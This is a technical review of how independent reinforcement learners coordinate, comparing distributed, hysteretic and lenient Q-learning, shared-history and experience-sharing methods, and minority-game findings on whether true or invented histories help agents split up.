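Lauer and Riedmiller (2000) introduced distributed Q-learning in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. In a game with a single state, the agent ignores lower rewards and estimates each action's value as the highest reward that action has ever produced. In the climbing game, both agents end up with an estimate of 11 for a and at most 7 for any other action, so both play a. To choose among equilibria, each agent keeps its current action until another has a strictly higher estimate, which makes both agents stick with the first good combination they find.

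Distributed Q-learning fails when rewards are noisy. Suppose that matching on b pays 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. Once an agent has received 14, it permanently values b at 14 and prefers it to a, even though a pays more on average. When Matignon and colleagues added such noise, the method's success rate fell from 100% to 7%.

Ignoring bad outcomes can also lead agents to incur more penalties. Matignon and colleagues simulated two predators that had to trap a prey together on a 10 × 10 grid, with a penalty if they collided or if one attacked without the other's support. In the last 1,000 trials, distributed Q-learners incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 2,325 for plain Q-learners, though the distributed learners caught more prey.

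In a splitting task, the method can fail even without noise because the agents do not share one reward. Suppose ten agents each need a free channel out of ten, and the agent on channel 4 leaves for one round to explore. Another agent lands on channel 4 alone and earns 1. Both agents now value channel 4 at 1. Since collisions cannot lower either estimate and no other channel's estimate can exceed 1, they will keep colliding there except when one of them explores.

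Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat proposed a compromise in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*. Each agent has two learning rates, a larger one for rewards above its current estimate and a smaller one for rewards below it. Suppose the rates are 0.1 and 0.01, and the row agent in the climbing game values a at 6.67. If its partner also plays a, the estimate rises to 6.67 + 0.1 × (11 − 6.67) = 7.10. If its partner plays b, the estimate falls only to 6.67 − 0.01 × (6.67 + 30) = 6.30. A plain Q-learner's estimate, with a rate of 0.1, would fall to 3.00.

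This is enough to change the ranking of the actions. Against a partner that chooses at random, an estimate Q stops drifting when its expected rises and falls cancel out. For action a, this happens when

0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (Q + 30) + 0.01 × Q,

which gives Q = 6.67. By the same calculation, the row agent's estimates for b and c level off at about 4.76 and 4.17, and the column agent's at about 3.33 and 5.42. Both agents therefore rank a first while they are still exploring. As exploration dies down, they play a together more and more often, and the estimate climbs towards 11. In the original experiments, hysteretic learners ended on the best outcome in 99.5% of trials and plain Q-learners in 12.1%.

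The drawback is that the two rates have to suit the payoffs. In this game, if the rate for bad news were more than a seventh of the rate for good news, the column agent would rank c above a. If the rate for bad news is too small, the agent can make the same mistake as a distributed learner. With rates of 0.1 and 0.01, two agents that settle on b when it pays either 14 or 0 come to value it at about 12.7, because they give the good rounds ten times the weight of the bad ones. That is more than the 11 they would earn from a. Matignon and colleagues add that the right setting also depends on how much the other agents explore.

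A lenient learner often ignores low rewards early on, when its partner has learned little, and ignores fewer of them later. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T, which starts at 50 and shrinks by 0.5% each time the agent takes that action. The agent always learns from a reward at least as high as its estimate, but learns from a lower one only with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where a larger θ makes it more lenient. With θ = 1, it learns from about 2% of lower rewards at the start and 39% after taking the action about 640 times, when T has fallen to 2.

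Wei and Luke ran the main methods on three versions of the climbing game that have the same average payoffs. They tuned every method separately for each version. The table shows how many of 10,000 runs ended with the agents on the best outcome.

| Learner | Fixed payoffs | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
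| Hysteretic | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| Lenient | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

The exact figures depend on the settings. In Matignon and colleagues' trials, for example, hysteretic learners never succeeded in the fully noisy game. In Wei and Luke's runs, noise made little difference to plain Q-learners, which seldom succeeded anyway, but greatly harmed distributed and hysteretic learners.

Lenient learning performs best in the table, but it needs time and tuning. Wei and Luke set θ to ten million for fixed payoffs, so the agents ignored nearly all bad results until they had taken an action thousands of times. For fully noisy payoffs they set it to 10. Choosing θ well therefore requires some idea of how noisy the task is. Starting estimates need tuning too, because a lenient learner does not lower them at first. The high starting estimates that helped the block pushers would severely impair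 it. In the climbing game, performance dropped quickly once the starting value exceeded about 10.

Even agents that have found the best outcome can lose it. In one of Wei and Luke's runs of the fully noisy game, both agents ranked action a first after about 2,000 rounds. They had stopped forgiving low rewards but were still exploring, and each agent's exploration lowered the other's estimate of a. By about round 2,500, both had switched to c. To reduce this risk, Wei and Luke make their agents stop exploring once the average temperature falls below 2, but agents that stop too early may not have found the best outcome yet.

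### Larger and more crowded groups

Matrix games have few agents and only one state. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) looked for limits to coordination in a larger task. Agents move around a square grid and try to reach a single goal. Each gets 1 for arriving and loses 0.005 for every step. The grids are 8 to 32 cells wide, the density is between 1/32 and 1/2 agents per cell, and the groups range from 2 to 288 agents. Yamaguchi trained agents in 19 combinations of grid size and density, with 50 runs of up to 1,500 episodes for each.

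Yamaguchi mapped each combination by two measures. The first is the share of test episodes in which every agent reaches the goal. The second is a stability index based on prediction errors, the gaps between old estimates and new evidence that drive each Q-learning update. These errors should stay widely spread if the other agents keep changing their behaviour, because the same action then keeps leading to different results. The index is 1 − v/v_max, where v is the variance of the errors and v_max is the largest variance of any combination.

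The map has three regimes. On small, sparse grids, agents reach the goal together and learning is stable. On large or crowded grids, which Yamaguchi calls the jammed or disordered regime, the whole group almost never arrives. A fragile regime lies between these two, where coordination forms, collapses and forms again. Sixteen agents on a 16 × 16 grid quickly learned to arrive together, while 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid went through repeated collapses. The groups are almost the same size and the second grid is less crowded, so the size of the grid matters as well as the number of agents.

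All the agents share one neural network, and each has a label that identifies it to the network. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, the regimes disappeared. Success no longer varied with density, and the agents reached neither stable nor fragile coordination. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the whole pattern, including the instability that breaks up coordination. This fits the idea that identical agents need some way to become different, but Yamaguchi ran the test only on the two smaller grids.

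The study is good evidence that coordination can break down as this task grows, but weak evidence that this happens in general. Its agents train one network on a common pool of experience, so they are not strictly independent learners. Learners with separate estimates would differ even without labels, so removing labels might have little effect on them.

Some of the pattern also comes from how the study measures results. Success requires every agent to arrive, which becomes less likely as agents are added, even if coordination gets no harder. If each agent arrived independently with probability 0.99, two agents would both arrive 98% of the time, but 256 would all arrive less than 8% of the time. The study sets the boundaries between regimes at the 60th percentiles of its own results, so about 40% of the combinations must count as high on each measure, however well the agents do overall.

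The stability index is also hard to interpret. An agent that never reaches the goal loses 0.005 at every step and can soon predict this almost perfectly, so its prediction errors may be small even though it has learned nothing useful. Yamaguchi describes the small, sparse grids as the stable ones in the main text, but an appendix reports larger error variance on the two smaller grids than on the two larger ones.

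Large groups of independent learners do not always fail. In a different task, simulated by Matignon and colleagues, 270 actuators on a surface pushed an object towards a target, each controlled by its own plain Q-learner. After 300 trials the agents' policies were still unstable, but they got the object to the target in about 20 steps, against a best possible result of about three. At most 16 actuators could affect the object at any moment, so each agent had to coordinate with far fewer others than the size of the group suggests.

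### The defenders' reply

Defenders of independent learning answer that many of these failures come from particular algorithms, and results from the climbing game support them. Hysteretic learners receive the same rewards as plain Q-learners and see nothing more of their partners, yet they solve the version with fixed payoffs almost every time. Local feedback therefore contained enough information to find the joint action that pays 11, and plain Q-learning lost that information by averaging the rewards. Independent learners can also succeed in some games by using plain Q-learning with a carefully chosen exploration schedule, or by using one of the methods with convergence guarantees.

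The reply is weaker when several obstacles occur together. Matignon and colleagues tested four methods in a two-stage game with noisy rewards and a penalty of 100 for failing to match. The best, hysteretic learning, succeeded in only 39% of trials. The remedies also rely on a shared reward, which agents in a splitting task usually lack. In the Honey-Jar Game of *The Coordination Gap* (2026), where agents do well by taking turns, Q-learners coordinate worse than agents that choose at random.

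Recent comparisons suggest that the problem is often inconsistency between training runs. In *Quantum Frog* (2026), agents must cross a road together. With one car, the best run of independent learners succeeded 79% of the time, slightly above the 75% for agents with centralised training. But across runs, the independent learners were more than 30 percentage points behind. They could learn to coordinate well, but in most runs they did not. This may not matter to a designer who can train many groups and keep the best, but agents that must learn while in use get only one run.

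Whether centralised training helps also depends on the task. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares 16 training algorithms in games that mix common and conflicting interests. Independent learners matched or beat centrally trained ones in games where agents gained from returning favours over a long period. They did worse in games that rewarded coordination or controlling free riders, which are the most relevant games for this report.

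Central learning does not guarantee coordination either. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) compared independent Q-learners with teams that learned one table of values for their joint actions, in a task where two predators hunted two prey on a grid. The centrally trained predators took longer to catch their prey and coordinated no more than the independent ones. One predator could catch prey alone, so the task rewarded teamwork less than the climbing game does.

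Atif and colleagues also found that, on their larger grid, which method won depended on whether the software broke ties between actions with equal estimates at random or by always taking the first action on its list. The agents had passed a check that they could beat random opponents, so their performance would not have revealed the problem. Some of the reported failures and successes of independent learners may come from software defaults like this one.

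## The view that sharing history helps

Independent learners often fail because they cannot tell what the others are doing, so an obvious remedy is to show them more of the past. The case for this remedy starts from a point in decision theory, that an agent can ignore information it does not need. Every joint policy that was available without a shared record is therefore still available with one, so the best available policy cannot be worse. People who give teams of language-model agents a shared memory rely on the same reasoning.

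Garrido-Merchán gives a single-agent example in which the value of remembering past results can be calculated exactly. The agent has three tries and two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Option B gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An agent that forgets its results averages 0.5 per try whichever option it takes, or 1.5 in total. An agent that remembers can start with B. If B gives a reward, the chance that it does so again is 2/3, so the agent stays with B and its expected total is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3 = 2.33. If B gives no reward, the agent switches to A and its expected total is 1. These two outcomes are equally likely and average 1.67, so memory adds 0.17 to the expected total.

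Information that one agent reveals can also help the others at its expense. For example, a radio that shows it has found a good channel may lose that channel to a neighbour. The argument is therefore about the best result for the group, and some members may not gain.

### An imaginary coordinator

Agents usually share only part of what they know. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, showed how to find the best joint policy in this case. Each of their agents has a current observation, a private memory of its own past, and access to a shared memory. After every round, the agents add some of their observations and actions to the shared memory. The method, known as the common-information approach, works as follows:

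1. Imagine a coordinator that sees the shared memory but none of the private data.
2. The coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to everything the agent might privately know. A radio's prescription might be to transmit if it has data waiting and otherwise to stay silent.
3. Each agent applies its prescription to its private data and acts.
4. The agents add to the shared memory. The coordinator uses the additions to update its beliefs about the environment and the private data, and then chooses the next prescriptions.

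No agent has to act as the coordinator, because the coordinator's choices depend only on the shared memory and each agent can work out the prescriptions for itself. Nayyar and colleagues proved that every joint policy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected loss, and vice versa. The best strategy for the imaginary coordinator therefore gives the agents their best joint policy.

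The shared information also makes the search easier. Suppose two agents each have two actions and see two binary signals, one common and one private. A strategy must name an action for each of the four combinations of signals, so each agent has 16 possible strategies and the pair has 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately. For each value, an agent has four possible prescriptions and the pair has 16, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs.

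The approach assumes that the agents all minimise the same cost. They must also know how the environment works, follow a fixed protocol for what goes into the shared memory, and agree on the coordinator's strategy. *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025) states that the agents follow their prescriptions by construction. A radio with its own interests, however, might transmit when its prescription is to stay silent.

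Independent learners have made no such agreement, so for them the result is only an upper bound. The coordinator chooses all the prescriptions together, so there is no uncertainty about which of two equally good arrangements the agents will pick. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a team as one decision-maker preserves the value of the best outcome but leaves out this problem. Learners also have to find out which information they can ignore. A Q-learner that receives a useless signal with ten values keeps a separate set of estimates for each value, so each set gets a tenth of its experience on average.

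Agents may never use the shared information. According to Garrido-Merchán, when agents become able to send messages without lowering their payoffs, every equilibrium they had before survives, because an agent loses nothing by ignoring messages that the others also ignore. A group that learns to ignore the messages has settled on one of these earlier equilibria.

Learners may not come close to the bound even with a full view of the environment. In another predator-prey comparison, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, found that central learners often did worse than independent ones even when the agents could see everything. The learners stored their values exactly in tables, so neural-network approximation errors cannot explain the result.

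Computing the bound is hard when the agents have a lot of private data. With three agents, eight possible private observations and four actions, Garrido-Merchán counts 4^8 = 65,536 prescriptions for each agent and about 280 trillion combinations for a single step. The approach is practical mainly when most of what the agents see is public.

*Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized Stochastic Control Systems with Partial History Sharing* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) adapts the approach to agents that do not know how their environment works. The agents learn the coordinator's strategy by trial and error and can get as close to the team optimum as the designer wants. In simulations with two users of one broadcast channel, the method converged to an optimal strategy. But the agents still need common knowledge of everyone's possible actions and observations, what each agent gets to see, how much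 future costs count, and an upper limit on the cost per step. If each agent runs its own copy of the coordinator, the copies must also explore in the same way, or the agents will follow mismatched prescriptions.

More recent work relaxes some of these requirements. In *Coordinated Communication and Inventory Optimization in Multi-Retailer Supply Chains* (2025), the coordinator also decides when retailers should share their demand figures, and the retailers don't have to share every detail of their histories. *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) covers agents that have separate rewards and put part of their observations into a common memory. These agents learn without a model of the environment, but they aim only for a Nash equilibrium, not the best joint outcome.

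### Taking turns with a record of the last winner

History can help two identical agents share a resource that can serve only one of them per round. If both go, neither gets it. Without memory, each goes with the same probability p in every round, so exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p). This is at most 1/2, reached when p = 1/2, so the agents waste at least half the rounds on average.

Now suppose both agents can see who won last. Until somebody has won, each goes with probability 1/2. After that, the last winner stays away and the other agent goes. The agents waste one round on average before the first win and none afterwards. Over 100 rounds they use the resource about 99 times, compared with 50 without memory. Random choice leads the agents to act differently once, and the record of who won lets them keep doing so.

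However, most of this gain comes from having any memory, shared or not. Suppose each agent remembers only its own last action and whether it won. An agent that won stays away next time, an agent that stayed away goes next time, and an agent that collided goes with probability 1/2. Once exactly one agent goes, they alternate from then on. If both stay away, they both go in the next round and collide before choosing at random again. The expected waste is therefore 1.5 rounds, compared with 1 round when the agents share a record.

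Three agents can take turns if they share a record of the last two winners, because the agent missing from the record goes next. Without a record, each agent could instead claim a slot in a repeating three-round cycle, much as players claim channels in the Musical Chairs algorithm.

A designer could write these rules down, but Q-learners would have to discover them. With the same record, one agent could also go every round while the other always stays away, which uses the resource just as fully. The fact that agents can take turns therefore does not determine which arrangement learners will reach.

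### Tan's hunters

In 1993, Tan measured how much each kind of sharing helped the hunters, which could see prey only within a limited range. A hunter that could see two cells in each direction had to learn how to act in 26 situations, one for each of the 25 possible positions of the nearest prey and one for no prey in sight.

A scout that could not catch prey helped a lone hunter, and helped more the farther it could see. Tan then let two hunters act as scouts for each other. The table shows how many steps they needed to catch a prey, compared with two hunters that shared nothing.

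| Hunters' range | During training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | More steps | No difference |
| Middle | No difference | Fewer steps |
| Longest | Fewer steps | Fewer steps |

At the shortest range of sight, the extra sensations slowed learning because a hunter kept losing sight of its prey before its partner could learn to follow its reports. The hunters that shared sensations eventually did as well as the others. This fits the argument from decision theory, which applies to the best policy, even if agents take longer to find it.

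Sharing episodes or policies, by contrast, sped up learning but did not improve final performance. When two hunters updated a single policy, for example, the policy received twice as many updates. Hunters that kept separate policies and averaged them every 10, 50 or 200 steps also learned faster than independent hunters. Novices improved fastest with episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey. Apart from learning from the expert, no way of sharing was clearly better than the others.

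Tan's strongest evidence for sharing came from tasks in which two hunters had to catch a prey together. Hunters that could see their partner, or that exchanged sensations with it, learned slowly at first but eventually performed better than independent hunters ever did. They started slowly because they had more situations to learn. A hunter with a range of two has 26 situations to learn if it tracks only the prey, but 676 (26 × 26) if it also tracks a partner, and a second partner would raise the number to 17,576.

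### Sharing a few experiences

In later work on sharing episodes, researchers studied which experiences are worth sending. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. Each agent stores its experiences in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. In the paper's method, each agent also copies its most surprising experiences into every other agent's buffer.

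An agent measures surprise by the size of the prediction error in its Q-learning update. Suppose a radio transmits successfully, and the reward and the future rewards it expects are together worth 1.54. If it had valued the action at 0.5, the error is 1.04. If it had valued the action at 1.5, the error is only 0.04, and the other agents would probably learn little from the experience. In one version of the method, an agent compares each error with those of its last 1,500 experiences and shares the experience only if the error is among the largest 10%.

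The main test was Pursuit, a game in which agents earn rewards only by tagging a target together from different directions. After 800,000 training steps, independent learners earned a total reward of 181.4, while learners that shared selectively earned 454.5. Selective sharing also beat independent learning in the other games, which included team battles and a two-player version of Space Invaders.

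Both groups used the same algorithm and settings, so the comparison does a good job of isolating the effect of sharing. Not all work in the field isolates a single change this way. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that papers often present complete algorithms without identifying which part of the system they change.

In Pursuit, performance peaked when agents shared about 1% to 10% of their experiences, and agents that shared everything ended up performing slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. The choice of experiences also mattered, since agents that shared a small random selection gained no significant advantage over independent learners.

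In Pursuit, agents must choose the same target but approach it from different sides. Selective sharing worked much better there than having all agents use copies of one network. Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain that a common network does poorly when agents need different roles. Exchanging a few experiences apparently still let the agents behave differently, but the result does not show that sharing would help agents in a pure splitting task, where they only need to differ.

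The method also requires interchangeable agents that have the same observations and actions and affect the environment in the same way. The sender uses its own prediction error to judge what will be useful to the receiver, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not expect this to work when the agents are very different.

### The curse of diversity

*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) may explain why sharing everything gave a poor result. In its experiments, groups of ten learners took turns playing a game, and each learner generated a tenth of the data and trained on all of it. The group members individually did worse than a single learner that trained on the same amount of data but generated all of it itself. This happened in most of 55 Atari games and in three of four simulated movement tasks.

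Lin and colleagues suspected that learners learn poorly from data generated by behaviour unlike their own. A learner that overestimates an action the others rarely take, for example, has to try the action itself to discover the error. To test the idea, they trained two learners on identical batches of data, 90% of which came from one learner and 10% from the other. The learner that supplied 10% did much worse. Since both saw the same situations, the gap must come from how little of the data that learner had generated.

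Simple fixes had drawbacks. A larger replay buffer helped in some movement tasks but not consistently in the Atari games. Smaller groups, or networks that shared some layers, improved the individual members but made them more alike, so having them vote on each action helped less. Lin and colleagues had more success training each member to predict the others' value estimates as a side task, which improved the network's internal representation of the game.

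This is a serious objection to pooling all experience, but the experiments did not involve coordination. Only one learner acted at a time, so the learners never had to adapt to each other. The group could often make up for its weak members by voting, which separate agents cannot do when each must choose its own action. The experiments also produced evidence in favour of shared data. Members of the diverse groups did better than the 10% learner, probably because ten different players explored more of the game.

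Selective sharing avoids much of the problem because most of each agent's data is still its own. If each of ten agents shares a fraction f of its experiences with all the others, its own experiences make up 1/(1 + 9f) of its buffer. This is 10% if they share everything, 53% if they share a tenth and 92% if they share a hundredth. These figures somewhat overstate how much of the training data is the agent's own, because the agents in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' study replay surprising experiences more often. A low volume of sharing is also not enough to produce a gain, as the random selections showed.

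Sharing everything is not always harmful. *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (Dahal and Vaezi, 2025) applied selective sharing to mobile-phone base stations that learn to limit interference with their neighbours. Stations that shared 75% less experience achieved 98% of the spectral efficiency (data carried per unit of bandwidth) of algorithms that shared everything. Selection reduced communication here but also slightly reduced performance, whereas in Pursuit it improved performance.

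### Sharing what is new

Agents can also share how unfamiliar their situations are without sharing their experiences. In *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing* (Jiang, Ding and Lu, 2024), each agent sends the others one number per step during training and nothing afterwards. In the simplest tasks, the number is 1/n, where n is how many times the agent has made its current observation. Each agent adds up everyone's numbers and treats the total as an extra reward.

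Suppose one agent stands on a switch that holds a door open, and its partner walks through the door into a new room. The first agent has stood there 100 times, so its own novelty is 0.01, which gives it little reason to stay. The partner's novelty is 1, so the shared bonus is 1.01, which encourages the first agent to keep the door open.

This bonus also rewards an agent for discoveries it did not help cause. A second bonus therefore measures the link between an agent's action and its partner's later discoveries. It equals z · log(p/π), where z is the partner's total later novelty, π is the probability that the agent normally takes the action, and p is the probability that it took the action in cases with the same z. If an agent normally steps towards the switch 25% of the time, but did so in 50% of the cases where its partner's later novelty totalled 10, the bonus is 10 × log 2, or about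 6.9. If the action and the discoveries are unrelated, p equals π and the bonus is zero.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method in three 30 × 30 grid worlds in which agents had to open doors for each other and received no reward until all of them reached a target room. Agents that used only their own novelty solved none of the tasks. Adding up everyone's novelty helped, and using both bonuses worked best in all three. The full method also did best in a cooking game, and it learned faster or won more often in combat tasks. The failures in these tasks came from poor exploration, and sharing a single number per step was enough to reduce them. However, every agent must be able to send its number to every other agent, and all of them receive the same reward for success.

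*MAGIC-MASK* (2025) uses shared information to keep agents from repeating each other's exploration. Every 50 steps, the agents receive a list of the states their peers have found most important and then explore similar states less. So far the method has worked with up to four agents over a simulated channel without delays or losses.

The timing of sharing can matter too. *Human-in-the-loop Learning Through Decentralized Communication Mechanisms* (2025) considers agents that care only about their immediate reward. It derives a condition under which a period without communication is better for the group than constant central sharing. The condition is easier to meet when many rounds remain after communication resumes. The pause likely helps because short-sighted agents with the same information all choose what currently looks best, so none of them tries the alternatives.

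## The view that shared history adds nothing or does harm

When agents need to split up, one reason not to show them the same record is that they may all react to it in the same way. Some physicists have gone further and argued that a true record is worth no more to the agents than an invented one. Both ideas come from the minority game as Challet and Zhang formulated it in 1997.

### Strategy tables

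In this version, every agent sees the last m winning sides and holds a few strategy tables. A table lists every possible record of that length and gives a choice for each. With m = 2 there are four records (AA, AB, BA and BB), so there are 2^4 = 16 possible tables. Each agent draws its tables at random before the game, usually two of them, and keeps them throughout. A round then works as follows:

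1. The agent finds the current record in its table with the most points and makes the choice listed there.
2. The side with fewer agents wins.
3. The agent gives a point to each of its tables that listed the winning side, whether or not it used that table.

Suppose the last two winners were B and then A. An agent's first table has 7 points and lists A for this record, and its second has 6 points and lists B. The agent chooses A. If B wins, the second table gains a point and ties the first. The agent can't change the entries in a table, so it learns only which table to use.

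Early simulations of the game seemed to favour more history. Challet and Zhang simulated 1,001 agents and found that attendance varied less when agents remembered eight rounds than when they remembered six, and less again with ten. When they mixed agents with memories of one to ten rounds, those with longer memories won more often, although the advantage levelled off at about six rounds.

### Volatility and alpha

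Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found that volatility depends almost entirely on the length of the record relative to the size of the group. They measured this with the ratio α = 2^m/N, the number of possible records divided by the number of agents. The table shows three cases for 101 agents with two lookup tables each. Volatility is again scaled so that coin flips give 0.25.

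| m | α | Possible tables | Clearly different tables | Copies of each in play | Volatility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04 | 16 | 8 | 25 | Far above 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 4.3 billion | 64 | 3 | Below 0.25, near the minimum |
| 10 | 10.1 | About 10^308 | 2,048 | 0.1 | Slightly below 0.25 |

The fourth column matters more than the third because two tables that differ in a single entry nearly always lead to the same choice. Kets explains that two tables produce distinctly different behaviour only if they disagree on every record or are uncorrelated, meaning that they agree on about half the records. Only about 2 × 2^m tables differ this much from one another.

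In the simulations by Savit and colleagues, 101 agents did best at m = 6, where α is 0.63, but they also did better than random choice at m = 5. The α at which volatility is lowest shifts as the group grows, and for very large groups it is the critical value, 0.3374. By the formulas Chakraborti and colleagues give for such groups, volatility is about 0.03 at the critical value, a ninth of the random baseline, and about 0.22 when α is 10.

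Below the critical value of α, volatility rises in proportion to the number of agents if the memory length m stays the same. A memory of five rounds that suits 101 agents would therefore work poorly for 1,001, because α would drop to 0.03.

### How agents crowd

Savit and colleagues explain the high volatility by following a single record, such as ABA. Suppose every agent's two tables have equal scores. When ABA first appears, the agents split almost evenly, and A narrowly wins. Every table that lists A for ABA gains a point. The next time ABA appears, an agent chooses A if either of its tables lists A. Only the quarter of agents whose tables both list B choose B, so about 76 of the 101 agents choose A and lose. The tables that list B then gain a point, so the scores are equal again and the process repeats.

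If this happened at every second appearance of each record, volatility would be about 3.3, or 13 times the random baseline. The swings are usually smaller because tables also gain points on other records in the meantime, so their scores are rarely exactly equal and one extra point changes fewer agents' choices.

*Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game* puts this in more general terms. Agents that use the same table form a crowd, and agents that use the opposite table form an "anticrowd" that cancels it out. If 12 agents use a table and 11 use its opposite, they shift attendance only as much as one agent would. If only two use the opposite table, they shift it as much as ten agents acting together. With a short record, many agents share each table, and the crowds are often much larger than their anticrowds. Near the critical value, the two are closer in size. With a very long record, hardly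 any agents share a table, and they behave almost independently.

Crowding also removes the predictive information from the history that agents can see. When Savit and colleagues ran 101 agents that each saw the last four winning sides (m = 4), those four did not help predict the next winner. The last five did, but the agents could not see the fifth. In this crowded regime, no agent won significantly more than half the time.

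### Invented histories

*Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (Cavagna, 1999) tested whether the shared history had to be true. In each round, all 101 agents saw the same random string of m winning sides in place of the real recent history. They looked it up in their tables and scored the tables by the side that actually won. Volatility was the same as with the true history at every m, including the values where it fell below the random baseline.

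However, every agent had to see the same string. When each agent got its own invented history, the group did no better than it would by flipping coins, whatever the value of m.

A shared signal can help agents split up even if it is meaningless. A traffic light holds no information about past traffic, but it lets one road go while the other waits. In the minority game, each string likewise divides the agents into those whose tables list A and those whose tables list B, and the scoring favours combinations of tables that keep the two groups about equal. Cavagna's experiment is therefore poor evidence that a public record is useless. Near the critical value, agents did much better with a common string than with private ones, and it made no difference whether the common string was true.

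The agents also kept learning from real results, because tables gained points according to which side actually won. In effect, Cavagna removed history as an input to decisions but kept it as training data. The paper *Minority Game* reports a similar objection from Savit, who argued that the two versions have essentially the same dynamics and information structure. A random string changes which row of the table the agents use next, but the tables still gain points from what happened the last time that row came up.

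### When the true history matters

Challet and Marsili, in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, replied that Cavagna's result holds only below the critical value. Their argument uses a measure of how much predictability the agents leave in the record:

H = Σ ρ(μ) · D(μ)²

The sum runs over all possible records μ, where ρ(μ) is the share of rounds in which the agents see μ and D(μ) is side A's average lead over side B in those rounds, counted in agents. Suppose m = 1 and each side wins half the time. If side A has five more agents than B on average after a win for A, and five fewer after a win for B, then H = 25. A newcomer could profit by always choosing the side that lost last time. If neither side has an average lead after any record, H is zero, even if attendance swings widely.

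Below the critical value, H is zero and all records are equally common, so a randomly drawn record is a fair substitute for the true one. Above it, H is positive and one side tends to win after certain records. This makes some records more common than others, because each record limits which records can follow. For example, ABA can be followed only by BAA or BAB, and if A usually wins after ABA, BAA comes up more often. The agents in effect face fewer than 2^m records, as if α were lower. In this range a lower α means less waste, and in simulations with m = 8 the true history gave lower volatility than a random one.

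This gives only limited support to the view that memory matters. Challet and Marsili add that invented records would work just as well if they appeared with the same frequencies as the true ones, so the order of events would still not matter.

In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues found a second exception, in which the true history does harm. They simulated up to 3,232 agents and averaged over 1,000 runs for each setting. When α was below about 0.2, volatility was higher with the true history than with an invented one, and the gap widened as the number of agents grew. With 101 agents, random variation between runs had hidden the difference.

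Ho and colleagues attribute the harm to a cycle in the true record. In a crowded game, the record tends to pass through every possible string twice in 2^(m+1) rounds, and each side wins once after each string. All the tables then have roughly equal scores again, so agents are ready to switch together. Invented records have no such cycle, so differences between scores can build up and more agents stay with one table. *Effective memory of the minority game* later compared the true record with random and periodic invented ones in the same regime.

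For agents with two tables each, the true history helps somewhat when α is above 0.34, makes no visible difference between about 0.2 and 0.34, and does harm below about 0.2.

### Private histories

If agents crowd because they all look up the same record, they might do better with different ones. In *Learning, competition and cooperation in simple games*, de Cara, Pla and Guinea gave each agent a record of its own last m choices and left the number of tables and the length of memory unchanged. Two agents with identical tables could then look up different rows and choose different sides. In the crowded regime, volatility was far lower than with the public record.

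Here the content of the history did matter. When de Cara and colleagues replaced each agent's own past with random strings, volatility returned to about 0.25 at every α, as it had when Cavagna gave agents separate invented histories. When the agents used their real pasts, they settled into a fairly small number of individual histories, some of which probably offset one another.

The same study shows that a public record can do harm even when agents can ignore it. In one version, agents could apply their tables either to the public record or to their own past, and they used whichever had scored better. In crowded games most agents used their own past, but a few kept using the public record, and volatility was higher than when no agent could use it. The argument that agents can ignore information they don't need concerns the best joint policy, whereas these agents each pursued their own score,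 and a few gained from the public record at the group's expense.

The public record did help agents that had only one table. Such an agent normally cannot adapt. But if it has chosen A three times and lost each time, its own record is AAA and the public record is BBB. If its table lists different choices for the two, it can correct itself by switching records. Over a wide range of α, groups of these agents did better than groups with more tables and the same choice of records.

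### Exact attendance

A record of winning sides leaves out how close each round was. Sasidevan (2015), in *Effect of detailed information in Minority Game*, gave agents the exact attendance in the last m rounds. With 101 agents, each strategy table then needs 102 rows for a memory of one round and 10,404 for two.

Most of these rows are rarely used, because attendance usually stays within about √N of the average. With one day of history, on the order of √N rows matter, or about 10 for 101 agents. With two days the number is on the order of N, and with three days N^1.5. Since coordination is best when the number of relevant rows is similar to the number of agents, two days should suit a group of any size.

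The simulation results were consistent with this. With a two-day memory, volatility in large groups was about 0.125, half that of random choice. A one-day memory worked for small groups but became worse than random choice at around 400 agents, and a three-day memory approached the performance of random choice as the group grew. By contrast, when agents see only the winning sides, the best memory length grows with the group, from about five rounds for 101 agents to eight or nine for 1,001.

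Volatility fell further, to about 0.09, when all the agents saw the same random number between 0 and N in place of the last attendance. True attendance clusters around N/2 and leaves most of the table unused, while a uniform random number uses every row. This is stronger evidence against the value of true history than Cavagna's, because the random signal was better than the real one at any memory length. The result also depends heavily on the tables. An agent that understood attendance figures would treat 50 and 51 as nearly the same, but a random table has unrelated entries for them.

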